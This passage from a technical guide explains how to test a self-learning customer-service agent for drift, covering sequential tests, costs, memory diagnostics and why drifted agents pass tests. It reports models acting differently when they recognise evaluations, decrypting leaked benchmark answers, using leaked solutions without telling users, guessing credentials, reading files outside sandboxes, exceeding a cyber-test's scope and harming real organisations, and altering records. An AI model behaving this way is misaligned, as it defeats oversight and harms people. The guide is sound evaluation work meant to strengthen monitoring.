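What counts as a case also depends on the operator's question. To test one copy of the assistant after its two months of learning, the operator can count each of the 765 chats as a case. But to estimate how often copies drift during two months of use, the operator has to count each copy's whole history as one case. Such histories are expensive. In *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to agents that adapt as they go, a long simulation cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another. Twenty histories at those prices would cost $1,000 to $3,000, and even if none of the copies drifted, the upper bound on the probability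 of drift would be about 15%.

### Testing every day

If the shop runs a fresh test every day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%, even if the assistant never changes. Testing ten categories separately each day would raise the number of tests from 30 to 300. The false alarm rate also rises above 5% if the shop rechecks one growing set of results each day and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05.

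The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 30 tests uses a significance level of 0.17%. This keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%, but each test needs about 1,550 cases per version to detect a rise from 1% to 3%, roughly double the earlier number. The correction also considers each day's results separately, so slightly bad results ten days in a row might never raise an alarm.

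### A test that can be read after every case

A sequential test accumulates evidence and allows the operator to look after each case. Suppose the shop has run the frozen copy so many times that it knows the approved violation rate is 1%, and it wants to detect a rise to 3%. It keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 3%, divided by their probability if the rate is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. After each case, the program multiplies it by:

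- 0.03 ÷ 0.01 = 3 if the assistant broke a rule; or
- 0.97 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.98 if it didn't.

The shop raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20. This happens if the third violation comes within the first 17 cases, the fourth within 72, the fifth within 127 or the sixth within 182. Each violation raises the ratio by about as much as 54 clean cases lower it.

It is easiest to see why false alarms stay rare by treating the ratio as money in a fair bet. The shop starts with $1, triples it after a violation and loses about 2% of it after a clean case. If the true rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is

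0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 ÷ 0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

so the shop neither gains nor loses on average, and no rule for when to stop can change that. Let q be the chance that the money ever reaches $20. A shop that stops at that point would have at least 20q dollars on average. A fair bet that starts with $1 can't average more than $1, so 20q ≤ 1 and q ≤ 5%. This limit covers the whole life of the test, however long it runs and however often someone looks.

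The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) uses in the same way to look for watermarks in text as it arrives. The test stops when the evidence reaches 1 ÷ α, which keeps the false alarm rate below α. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that the running likelihood ratio is equivalent to Wald's classic sequential test without the lower limit at which the tester would accept that nothing has changed.

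To estimate how long detection takes, it helps to use logarithms, because they turn the multiplication into addition. When the true rate is 3%, each case adds on average

0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0132

to the logarithm of the ratio. The alarm is at ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the test needs about 3.00 ÷ 0.0132 ≈ 230 cases on average. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) gives this formula as an approximation with a correction term. The correction matters a little here because the ratio triples at the last violation and usually jumps past 20, which brings the average closer to 260. If the true rate is 10%, the average is only about 40.

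Most of the large reduction from 765 cases per version comes from treating the 1% as known. A fixed-size test under the same assumption would need only about 300 cases for 80% power. The sequential test's main advantages are that it can stop early when drift is severe and that frequent checks don't add false alarms.

The known rate also has to be right. If the approved version's true rate is 1.9%, the ratio tends to rise and the test will eventually raise an alarm even though nothing has changed. A cautious operator can use the upper end of the plausible range for the approved rate, because the 5% limit still holds if the true rate is lower.

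Drift that starts late takes longer to detect. After 500 cases at the approved rate, the ratio will typically have fallen to about 0.01, and it takes about 600 more cases at 3% to reach the alarm level of 20. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring after deployment as change-point detection, which looks for a shift at an unknown time and balances false alarms against delay in detection. One standard method, CUSUM, resets the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This replaces the shop's lifetime limit on false alarms with a minimum average gap between them. With the alarm at 10,000 instead of 20, the average gap is at least 10,000 cases, and the test detects a rise to 3% after about 700 cases.

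### Detecting any change in the outputs

The tests described so far require someone to define a violation. A distribution test is broader and checks whether two systems produce the same range of outputs with the same frequencies. Researchers have mainly used such tests to find unannounced changes in models that suppliers run on their own computers and customers reach through an API, a connection between programs.

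Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to an API, and collected several replies from each. They compared replies position by position and counted the matching tokens. By this measure, "We will trace it" and "We will refund it" match in three of four positions, counting each word as a token. If k is the number of matches, the distance between systems P and Q is:

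distance = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

The distance is zero on average if the systems are the same. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and calculate the distance each time.

With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights or adding a watermark. It also detected further training with more than 50% power after one pass through the training data, even when the model had trained on computer code and the test used Wikipedia text. When the team checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models, 11 served something different from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than $1.

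Later methods are much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. At the same model's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. With so many checks, an ordinary 5% threshold would have raised alarms constantly, so they required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. The suppliers they contacted about earlier suspected changes either didn't reply or declined to give details. The method also works only on services that return these probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on one large marketplace did.

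*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for services that return only text. The researchers looked for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. A very small change to the model can then make one of the two stop appearing. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a supplier's public notice that it had replaced the model. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

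Other tests need more access to the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that compares each API reply with about 100 replies from a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, so testers can't use it on closed models.

For the refund assistant, these checks are a cheap way to notice that the supplier has changed the model. They can't detect the day-41 note about early refund offers, because sending a bare "x" to the model bypasses the memory store. The shop could run a distribution test on the whole agent instead, but an agent that learns every day will nearly always differ from its frozen copy. The distance the test measures also has little to do with the rules. Replacing "trace" with "refund" changes one token, while adding "Sorry," to the start of a reply shifts every later token and can remove all the matches. An alarm from a distribution test is therefore a reason to run the known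 cases, but it doesn't establish that the agent has drifted.

### What the tests cost

The best price data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on standard benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $0.44 per task for airline customer service, ranging from $0.01 to $3.61 depending on the model and harness. Fixing software bugs cost a median of $3.26 per task. More recent figures are of the same order. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, gives a conservative price of $1.44 per case with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

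| Plan | Runs | At $0.44 | At $1.44 | At $3.26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential test, average length when the true rate is 3% | 260 | $114 | $374 | $848 |
| 200 cases on both versions | 400 | $176 | $576 | $1,304 |
| 765 cases on each version | 1,530 | $673 | $2,203 | $4,988 |
| 50 cases on both versions every day for a year | 36,500 | $16,060 | $52,560 | $118,990 |

The refund assistant is closest to the $0.44 column, so a thorough test would cost the shop several hundred dollars. These figures cover only the charges for running the agents. They exclude the staff time needed to write cases and review results, the cost of replaying past tasks to find the cause of drift, and the value of any useful learning lost in a reset.

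Longer tasks cost far more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over a benchmark of software tasks that involve images can cost more than $2,200. In *Video2World* (2026), agents that rebuild interactive worlds from videos cost from under $2 to about $14 per attempt, and the slowest agent averaged 82 minutes. With 50 running at once, 1,530 runs at that speed would take about 42 hours, compared with about an hour for the same number of refund chats if each takes two minutes. Repeating the tests multiplies both the cost and the time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running the leaderboard's $40,000 set of evaluations eight times would cost about $320,000.

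Researchers have found ways to run fewer tasks, but most suit purposes other than detecting drift. Ndzomga cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% by keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. The smaller set preserved the ranking of agents well but predicted their scores less reliably, and Ndzomga reserves the full benchmark for drift monitoring and some other uses. For the refund assistant, the filter would remove the most important cases, because the approved version passes nearly all of them.

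Selecting tasks the agent is likely to fail has a similar drawback. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), some selections found failures sooner but gave worse estimates of the overall success rate. They can still be useful as an early warning if the shop runs both versions of the agent on the same selection. In that paper, running 20% of a coding benchmark's tasks cost $41 to $80, compared with about $225 for all of them.

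*EarlyEval* saves money in another way, by predicting a run's result from its first steps and stopping once confidence in the prediction is high enough. This is risky for detecting drift, because a drifted assistant might behave normally at first and go wrong only at the payment. But it is safe to stop a run as soon as the assistant makes a forbidden payment, because the run has failed whatever happens next.

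### How often to test

Suppose the shop tests every T days, each test detects the drift with probability w, and the results take L days to arrive. If drift can begin at any time, the first test comes T ÷ 2 days later on average, and each miss adds another T days. The average time before anyone notices is:

delay = T × (1 ÷ w − 1 ÷ 2) + L

With 80% power and immediate results, this is three quarters of the interval. If the assistant handles 500 chats a day, the numbers are:

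| Interval between tests | Average delay | Chats handled before detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.75 days | 375 |
| 7 days | 5.25 days | 2,625 |
| 30 days | 22.5 days | 11,250 |

Replacing one large monthly test with small weekly ones barely shortens the average delay in detecting drift. With a quarter of the cases, each weekly test has a power of only about 30% against a rise from 1% to 3%, so the average delay is about 20 days. The shop would also have about four times as many chances of a false alarm. Weekly batches make more sense as parts of one sequential test, which carries the evidence over from week to week.

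The shop can weigh the price of testing against the harm from delay. Let c be the cost of a test, r the number of times drift begins per day, and d the daily cost of drift that nobody has noticed. With 80% power, the total daily cost is c ÷ T + 0.75 × r × d × T, which is lowest when:

T = √[c ÷ (0.75 × r × d)]

Suppose a test costs $673 and drift begins once every 100 days on average. If drift raises the rate of improper refunds from 1% to 3%, it adds ten a day, which cost $400 at $40 each. The best interval is √(673 ÷ 3) ≈ 15 days, at a total cost of about $90 a day. Testing weekly or monthly would cost $110 to $120 a day, so the exact interval isn't critical, but testing daily would cost about $676 a day. The estimate is weak because nobody has measured r, the rate at which drift begins. The formula also assumes that drift loses money at a steady rate, which would be wrong for an agent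 that can delete a customer database in a single action.

In published cases, faults have often taken a long time to find. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 2026 episode in which the company took 34, 15 and 4 days to reverse three changes to Claude Code. The last change, an instruction to write shorter replies, had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If that meant a fall from 80% to 77%, a comparison using different cases for each version would need about 2,900 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

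Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. Testing after each change is usually better than testing on a fixed schedule, but a learning agent changes itself after most chats. The refund assistant's operator could instead run a few late-parcel chats after every 20 new notes, which would catch a sudden collapse for a few dollars, and run the large test every two weeks to look for smaller changes.

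When a test finds drift, the shop has to decide how far back to check refunds. A test with 80% power misses real drift one time in five, so the drift may have begun before the last passed test. Going back to the test before that one allows for one such miss. With tests every 15 days and 500 chats a day, that means up to 15,000 chats, although a program that checks logged payments against the rules can narrow them down before anyone reads them.

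## Why can a drifted agent still pass its tests?

Power calculations assume that the refund assistant treats test customers like real ones and that the known cases resemble real chats. If either assumption fails, the assistant can pass its tests for months while offering refunds that customers didn't request, and running more cases of the same kind may not help.

### The agent recognises the test

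A test chat can differ from a real one in small ways, such as sequential order numbers, customers who never misspell a word, or a payment function that responds instantly. Models have become good at detecting such clues. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

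Models don't always mention that they have noticed a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a tool that translates activations into plain language. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, an early version of the model supported a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the activations as representing "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Searching transcripts for remarks about tests therefore undercounts how often models notice them.

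The newer Mythos 5.2 seems even more aware of being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the model's system card, in which an AI judge connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

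It isn't obvious whether an agent that recognises a test will behave better or worse in it. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 apparently recognised that an environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Federico Cassano, research lead on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to earn a higher reward. He was talking about training and gave no figures, but a model that does this could look worse in a test than it is with customers.

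Most experiments that measured an effect found that models behave better when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts.

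For the refund assistant, suppose drift has raised the rate of unrequested offers from 2% to 10%. The assistant recognises 80% of test chats, and in those it still makes offers at the old 2% rate. The test then measures:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

Detecting a rise from 2% to 10% with 80% power takes about 135 cases per version, and detecting a rise from 2% to 3.6% takes about 1,660. A note about customer ratings may have less influence in a chat that looks like an exercise, even if the assistant isn't hiding anything.

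The shop can check for the problem by using peralice's method to run the same cases with and without a line announcing a test. If the results differ, the ordinary scores are suspect. If they don't, the assistant may be unaffected, or it may have recognised both runs as tests.

The best response is to test with material from real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays past conversations and has a new model write the next response. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's traditional tests as tests 99.72% of the time, and OpenAI found that context from real use seems to reduce such recognition significantly. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking was deployed, OpenAI recorded forecasts of how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. According to Digital Today, most were accurate, but the forecast for one form of cheating was wrong by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI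 now reports replays of both ChatGPT and internal traffic in a system card.

Replay is harder to use with an agent that learns, because the agent may remember the original chat. If a customer complained on day 50 and the assistant wrote a note about it, replaying that complaint on day 60 tests the assistant's memory of the answer. The shop can avoid this by saving the assistant's state each night and giving the saved copy the next day's messages.

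### The agent has learned the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test score can improve a lot without a matching improvement elsewhere. The test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material.

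| Training material | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- |
| None of the special material | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resists the temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the assistant also reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of chats advising users on their own dilemmas | about 1% |

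Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice chats scored about the same on the test but did better in the audits. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas resembling the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

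They trained the weights on purpose, but a learning agent can end up in the same position by accident. After the late-parcel incident, a manager tells the refund assistant not to offer money for late parcels, and the assistant writes down the instruction. It now passes every test case about late parcels but may still offer $40 for a scratched lamp. Zhao and colleagues' agents repaired old failures without improving on new tasks, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

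The test cases can also reach the agent directly. An engineer may paste a failed case into the prompt as an example. Test chats may be stored in the same log as real ones, and a background process may turn them into notes or the supplier may collect them as training data. If someone publishes the cases, an agent with web access can look them up.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an extreme version. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, and some of the test's answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it might be taking a test and identified which one. It then found the encryption method and password in public code and, The Decoder reports, decrypted all 1,266 answers.

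The leaks raised the score only slightly in this case. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in one set of runs and repeated those problems with the leaks removed. The model still got eight of them right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Leaks into training data can affect scores more. The security company Endor Labs counted 38 cheated solutions among Fable 5's 200 coding tasks, almost all of them fixes memorised in training. Endor Labs says that no prompt instruction can prevent this.

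A tester also can't rely on the agent to report leaked answers. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose solutions were still in the files, and 70.1% of the time, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user.

Secret cases that the shop replaces regularly are the natural defence. New cases may be harder than old ones, so a lower score on them proves little by itself. The frozen copy can correct for this because it has learned nothing since approval:

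excess gap = (current on old − current on new) − (frozen on old − frozen on new)

Suppose the current assistant passes 96% of the old cases and 70% of the new ones, while the frozen copy passes 96% of the old and 95% of the new. The excess gap is 26 − 1 = 25 percentage points, which suggests that the current assistant has learned little beyond the old cases. The shop should move a case to the old set as soon as anyone has used it to correct the assistant. Recording when each case was written also helps, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now identifies which of its alignment tests the company built after training.

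Rewording the test cases isn't enough if they all have the same form. If every case were a question about the rules, the tests would miss an assistant that can state the $100 limit but ignores it when paying. AgingBench examines this gap between answering questions and carrying out tasks.

### The fault needs a rare trigger

Suppose the refund assistant has a note saying that gift-card orders have no receipt, so it can skip the check. Only one chat in 1,000 involves a refund on a gift-card order. A random set of 765 chats will contain none of them with probability

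0.999⁷⁶⁵ ≈ 47%

At 500 chats a day, real customers bring up the situation about every second day.

Even if the random set includes a gift-card refund, the failure will probably go unnoticed. An assistant that breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary chats will already produce about eight violations in 765 cases. If it also fails on every gift-card refund, its overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. Detecting that increase with 80% power requires more than 160,000 cases per version, according to the earlier formula.

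Twenty cases about gift cards would expose the fault, but someone has to think of testing gift cards first. The memory store is a good place to find such topics. The shop could have a program write a matched pair of cases for the situation described in each of the 213 notes. Running every pair once on both versions would take 852 chats, or about $375 at $0.44 each. These tests would still miss faults caused by several notes in combination or by changed weights.

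A shop could check its test cases for the gaps that Anthropic lists in its own automated audit. These include very long sessions, tasks shared between several agents, languages other than English, and tasks that the agent can't complete without breaking a rule. Long sessions deserve particular attention because compaction may have removed one of the refund rules by the end.

Failure rates on targeted tests don't show how often customers are affected. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult real conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The shop can estimate the failure rate across all chats by multiplying the test's failure rate by the share of chats that involve the situation tested. If 0.1% of chats involve gift cards and the assistant fails 80% of those, it will fail in 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.08% of all chats, or about 12 a month.

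Some faults are too rare for behavioural tests to catch reliably. Anthropic says that no feasible number of investigations could characterise some behaviours well, and considers this an inherent limit of such tests. For example, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment for the test) in one of thousands of trials. Replay doesn't remove this limit. OpenAI notes that it represents only risks that occur often enough in current traffic. A program that checks every logged payment is more useful for catching rare breaches, provided they show in the log.

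In theory, a model could deliberately misbehave so rarely that a short test would miss it. Anthropic tried to measure this ability by telling models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without a source of randomness or a procedure in the prompt, Mythos 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting. For now, rare situations are probably a larger concern than deliberately rare misbehavior.

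### The approved version had the same fault

A baseline includes the approved version's mistakes. If that version and the current one both accept doctored receipts, comparing them won't reveal the problem, and a shop that relies on the comparison alone will keep paying out on those receipts.

Anthropic found a fault that had passed from one model version to the next. It gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every production model tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run, so comparing any two of them would have shown no difference in this behaviour. Some of Anthropic's training environments had accidentally rewarded it, and staff noticed only when they reviewed training runs by hand. Earlier checks had used less capable models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, and nobody had rechecked the old environments after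 the checks improved.

A pass-or-fail score can also hide drift when an agent already fails every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 went beyond guessing passwords and attempted more serious ways around the restrictions. If a later version did this in 60% of runs, the failure rate would still be 100%, but scoring the severity of each failure would reveal the change.

Besides judging both versions against the specification, the shop should rerun the frozen copy whenever someone adds a new kind of case. Looking back this way has turned up old faults. After the partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, a search of earlier results showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic also scanned about 141,000 old transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed some transcripts, including one with a January 2026 incident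 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Live cases and outside auditors

The shop can also place known cases in live traffic, as retailers do with mystery shoppers. An employee orders a real lamp, the warehouse delays it, and the employee complains through the ordinary chat. The assistant has no simulated environment to recognise. A few of these chats could catch a large jump in unrequested offers, but the method is too slow and expensive to detect a small one. The assistant may learn from the staged chats, so the shop should delete any notes they produce.

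This is reasonable for a $40 refund, which the employee can return, but live tests of more powerful agents can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

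People who didn't write the tests are more likely to think of situations the writers missed. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the recent incidents involving cybersecurity and the sandbox. New scenarios also reveal new faults, even within one field of research. After Anthropic had made substantial progress on the original blackmail test, a follow-up study published on its research blog found agents in other simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

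How much an outside audit adds depends on what the auditors can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A review of a report can mainly check its reasoning, but an auditor who can run new cases on the agent and read its logs can find faults that the report omits. The refund assistant's auditor should have that access and be free to report what they find.

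### How much a pass is worth

A clean result on 300 independent cases normally puts the violation rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That holds for situations like those in the cases, on the day of the test, if the agent behaves the same way outside it. Suppose instead that the agent recognises a share r of the n test cases and never breaks a rule in those. Only the other cases provide any evidence, and the upper bound becomes approximately:

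3 ÷ [n × (1 − r)]

With n = 300 and r = 80%, the bound rises from 1% to 5%. If r is 99.72%, as in OpenAI's traditional tests of GPT-5.2, fewer than one unrecognised case remains on average, so the result sets no useful limit. These are worst-case figures, because recognising a test often changes behaviour only a little. Still, OpenAI says of GPT-6 Astra that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

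The shop can check whether its test detects drift by running it on an assistant known to have drifted. It can add the day-41 note about early refund offers to a clean copy, replay customer messages to confirm that the copy now offers money without being asked, and then run the known cases on it. If the copy passes, a pass by the live assistant is poor evidence that it doesn't have the same fault.

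## Which memory or component is responsible for the drift?

Suppose the refund assistant fails its clean-room test. It broke the rules in 1% of cases when the shop approved it, and it now breaks them in 11%. The shop must find the cause before choosing a repair. Clearing the memory store won't help if the fault is in the weights, and deleting all 213 notes is wasteful if one of them caused the drift. The shop will do the least work if it tests whole components first and examines single notes only once it knows that memory is at fault.

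### Exchanging whole components

If the shop has also had the model retrained on its recent chats, both the weights and the memory differ from the approved version. The shop can build four assistants, one for each combination of old or new weights with old or new memory, and run the same cases on each. The table gives invented violation rates.

| | No memory | Current memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
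| **Original weights** | 1% | 6% |
| **New weights** | 2% | 11% |

The new weights alone add 1 percentage point and the memory alone adds 5. If the two effects simply added up, the assistant with both would break the rules in 7% of cases. The remaining 4 points are the interaction:

interaction = both − weights alone − memory alone + neither = 11 − 2 − 6 + 1 = 4 points

Retraining might, for example, have made the model readier to follow its own notes, which does little harm until there are notes to follow.

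Because of the interaction, the amount of the rise attributed to memory depends on how it is measured. Giving the memory to the original model adds 5 points, but taking it away from the current assistant removes 9. Restoring the original weights removes 5. The two removals add up to 14 points, more than the actual rise of 10, because both count the interaction. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, gives a single figure for each component by averaging its effect over every order in which the components could be added. It assigns 7 points to memory (the average of 5 and 9) and 3 to the weights (the average of 1 and 5). The removal figures are more useful for choosing a repair, because they show that clearing the memory would bring the rate down to 2%, while restoring the weights would bring it only to 6%.

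An interaction takes many more cases to detect than a single effect, because all four versions contribute random variation. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power as before, the number of cases per version is:

n = 7.85 × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four versions] ÷ 0.04² = 7.85 × 0.184 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 900

That makes about 3,600 chats, which cost $1,590 at $0.44 each. Detecting the effect of memory alone, a rise from 1% to 6%, takes about 210 cases per version, so a shop on a small budget can show that memory has an effect without measuring the interaction.

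The number of versions needed to test every combination doubles with each component, so testing weights, memory, tools and workflow would need 16. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a full test of this kind, with eight versions, for three tools in an agent that translates mathematics into machine-checkable form.

Each exchange should change only one thing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a comparison no longer isolates memory if the prompt, the token budget or the set of tasks also changes. This is difficult because removing the notes also shortens the prompt. The guide calls for at least three versions in any test of memory. For the refund assistant, a useful third version would contain 213 harmless notes of similar length.

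*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares learning through weights with learning through memory, although it measures task success rather than violations. Agents built on Qwen3.5-9B worked through 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one code library or correcting queries to one database. Some kept earlier attempts in their prompts, some updated their weights by reinforcement learning after each round, some did both, and some did neither. Average success was 28.8% with neither, 37.0% with weight updates, 49.4% with the best form of memory, and 51.6% with both. Weight updates alone added 8.2 points and memory alone added 20.6, but together they added 22.8, which is 6 less than the sum of their separate gains, so their benefits partly overlapped.

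In their results, agents with memory increasingly submitted database queries without trying them out first. On the last task of one run, none of the 16 attempts with memory included a trial query, while all 16 attempts by the original agent did. Reinforcement learning brought the trial queries back. If an investigator restored the combined agent's original weights, the trial queries would therefore probably disappear, and the investigator might blame those weights even though memory had caused the agent to skip the trial queries.

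In self-distillation, a model learns from its own answers after seeing feedback on them. This reduced success on tasks with everyday apps from 57.7% to 44.8% in agents without memory, but only from 78.2% to 76.8% in agents with the best form of memory. A good memory may therefore hide damage to the weights until somebody clears the memory. This evidence is only suggestive, because Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a separate agent for each combination, whereas the shop would swap parts of one finished assistant.

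### Finding the stage of memory that fails

If memory is responsible, the shop still doesn't know whether the assistant failed to store something, failed to find it, or found it and misused it. AgingBench, published in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, May 2026, later revised), separates these possibilities. Zhu, Ro and colleagues distinguish four kinds of decay, which they call aging.

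| Kind | Example in the refund assistant | What AgingBench measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | A rewritten summary drops the order number a manager approved | Share of facts no longer in memory at the end |
| Interference | The approval is still stored, but a search returns approvals for similar orders | Fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory |
| Revision | The returns address has changed, and the assistant gives the old one | Share of changed facts answered with another version |
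| Maintenance | A new model takes over the notes and deletes useful ones | Extra facts lost compared with a run without the change |

The benchmark has six scenarios, including a research assistant and a keeper of project decisions. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems with six models, in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. A program generates each history and plants facts in it. For example, it plants a user's library membership number and, in later sessions, the numbers of the user's uncle and cousin. Because the right answers are known in advance, the program can score replies by fixed rules without an AI judge.

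At up to ten checkpoints, the agent answers the same test questions from a read-only copy of its memory. A strong model given the whole history answered 99% of them correctly, which is good evidence that the questions are fair. Testing one memory system with one model on 18 histories cost between about $1 and $18 in model charges.

To locate a failure, the researchers ask each question under three conditions:

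1. the agent works as deployed;
2. a perfect search replaces the agent's own search, but the agent keeps the memory it wrote; and
3. the agent gets the relevant passages from the original history, so neither its search nor its writing matters.

If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the shares of correct answers, the errors are:

- read error = A₂ − A₁
- write error = A₃ − A₂
- use error = 1 − A₃

Suppose the shop asks the refund assistant 100 questions about which refunds managers have approved. It gets 60 right as deployed, 85 with a perfect search and 97 with the original chats. Of the 40 errors, 25 come from searching memory, 12 from writing to it and 3 from using the information. The shop should improve the search first, and a better model would probably help little.

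The perfect search also returns competing entries, such as approvals for other orders, without marking the right one, so the agent still has to tell them apart. When an agent has no search because its whole memory is in the prompt, a program checks whether the memory text contains the right answer. If the answer is missing, the fault is in writing to memory. If it is there but the agent overlooked it, the benchmark counts a read error.

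Zhu and colleagues say that the three numbers point to a likely stage but don't divide the causes exactly. The use error is a lower bound because the third condition supplies clean passages. For the memory system Mem0, the use error after 50 sessions was 2% with clean passages and 20% when the researchers mixed the same passages into what the model had actually seen.

In one of their cases, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank and a friend's app works with StarlingBank. Asked which bank the user's own app works with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six had stored everything they needed and answered correctly when given a perfect search. Simple retrieval, for instance, had found the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but not the earlier one that showed whose app "it" was. The other three had lost the information when writing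 to memory. Mem0, for example, had saved the StarlingBank sentence without its subject and had no note connecting ZephyrBank to the user's app, so it could answer correctly only when given the original conversation. An operator who saw only the answers could not have known that these systems needed different repairs.

#### What a better model repairs

The table shows losses between session 8 and session 50 for four of the memory systems. In each cell, the first figure is for a weak model, GPT-4o mini, and the second for a strong one, GPT-6 Luna.

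| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple retrieval from the raw history | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| A notebook that the model edits | 0.76 → 0.09 | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.06 |
| A summary of older sessions plus the latest one in full | 0.88 → 0.97 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.19 → 0.04 |
| MemoryOS, which sorts memories into pages and topics | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

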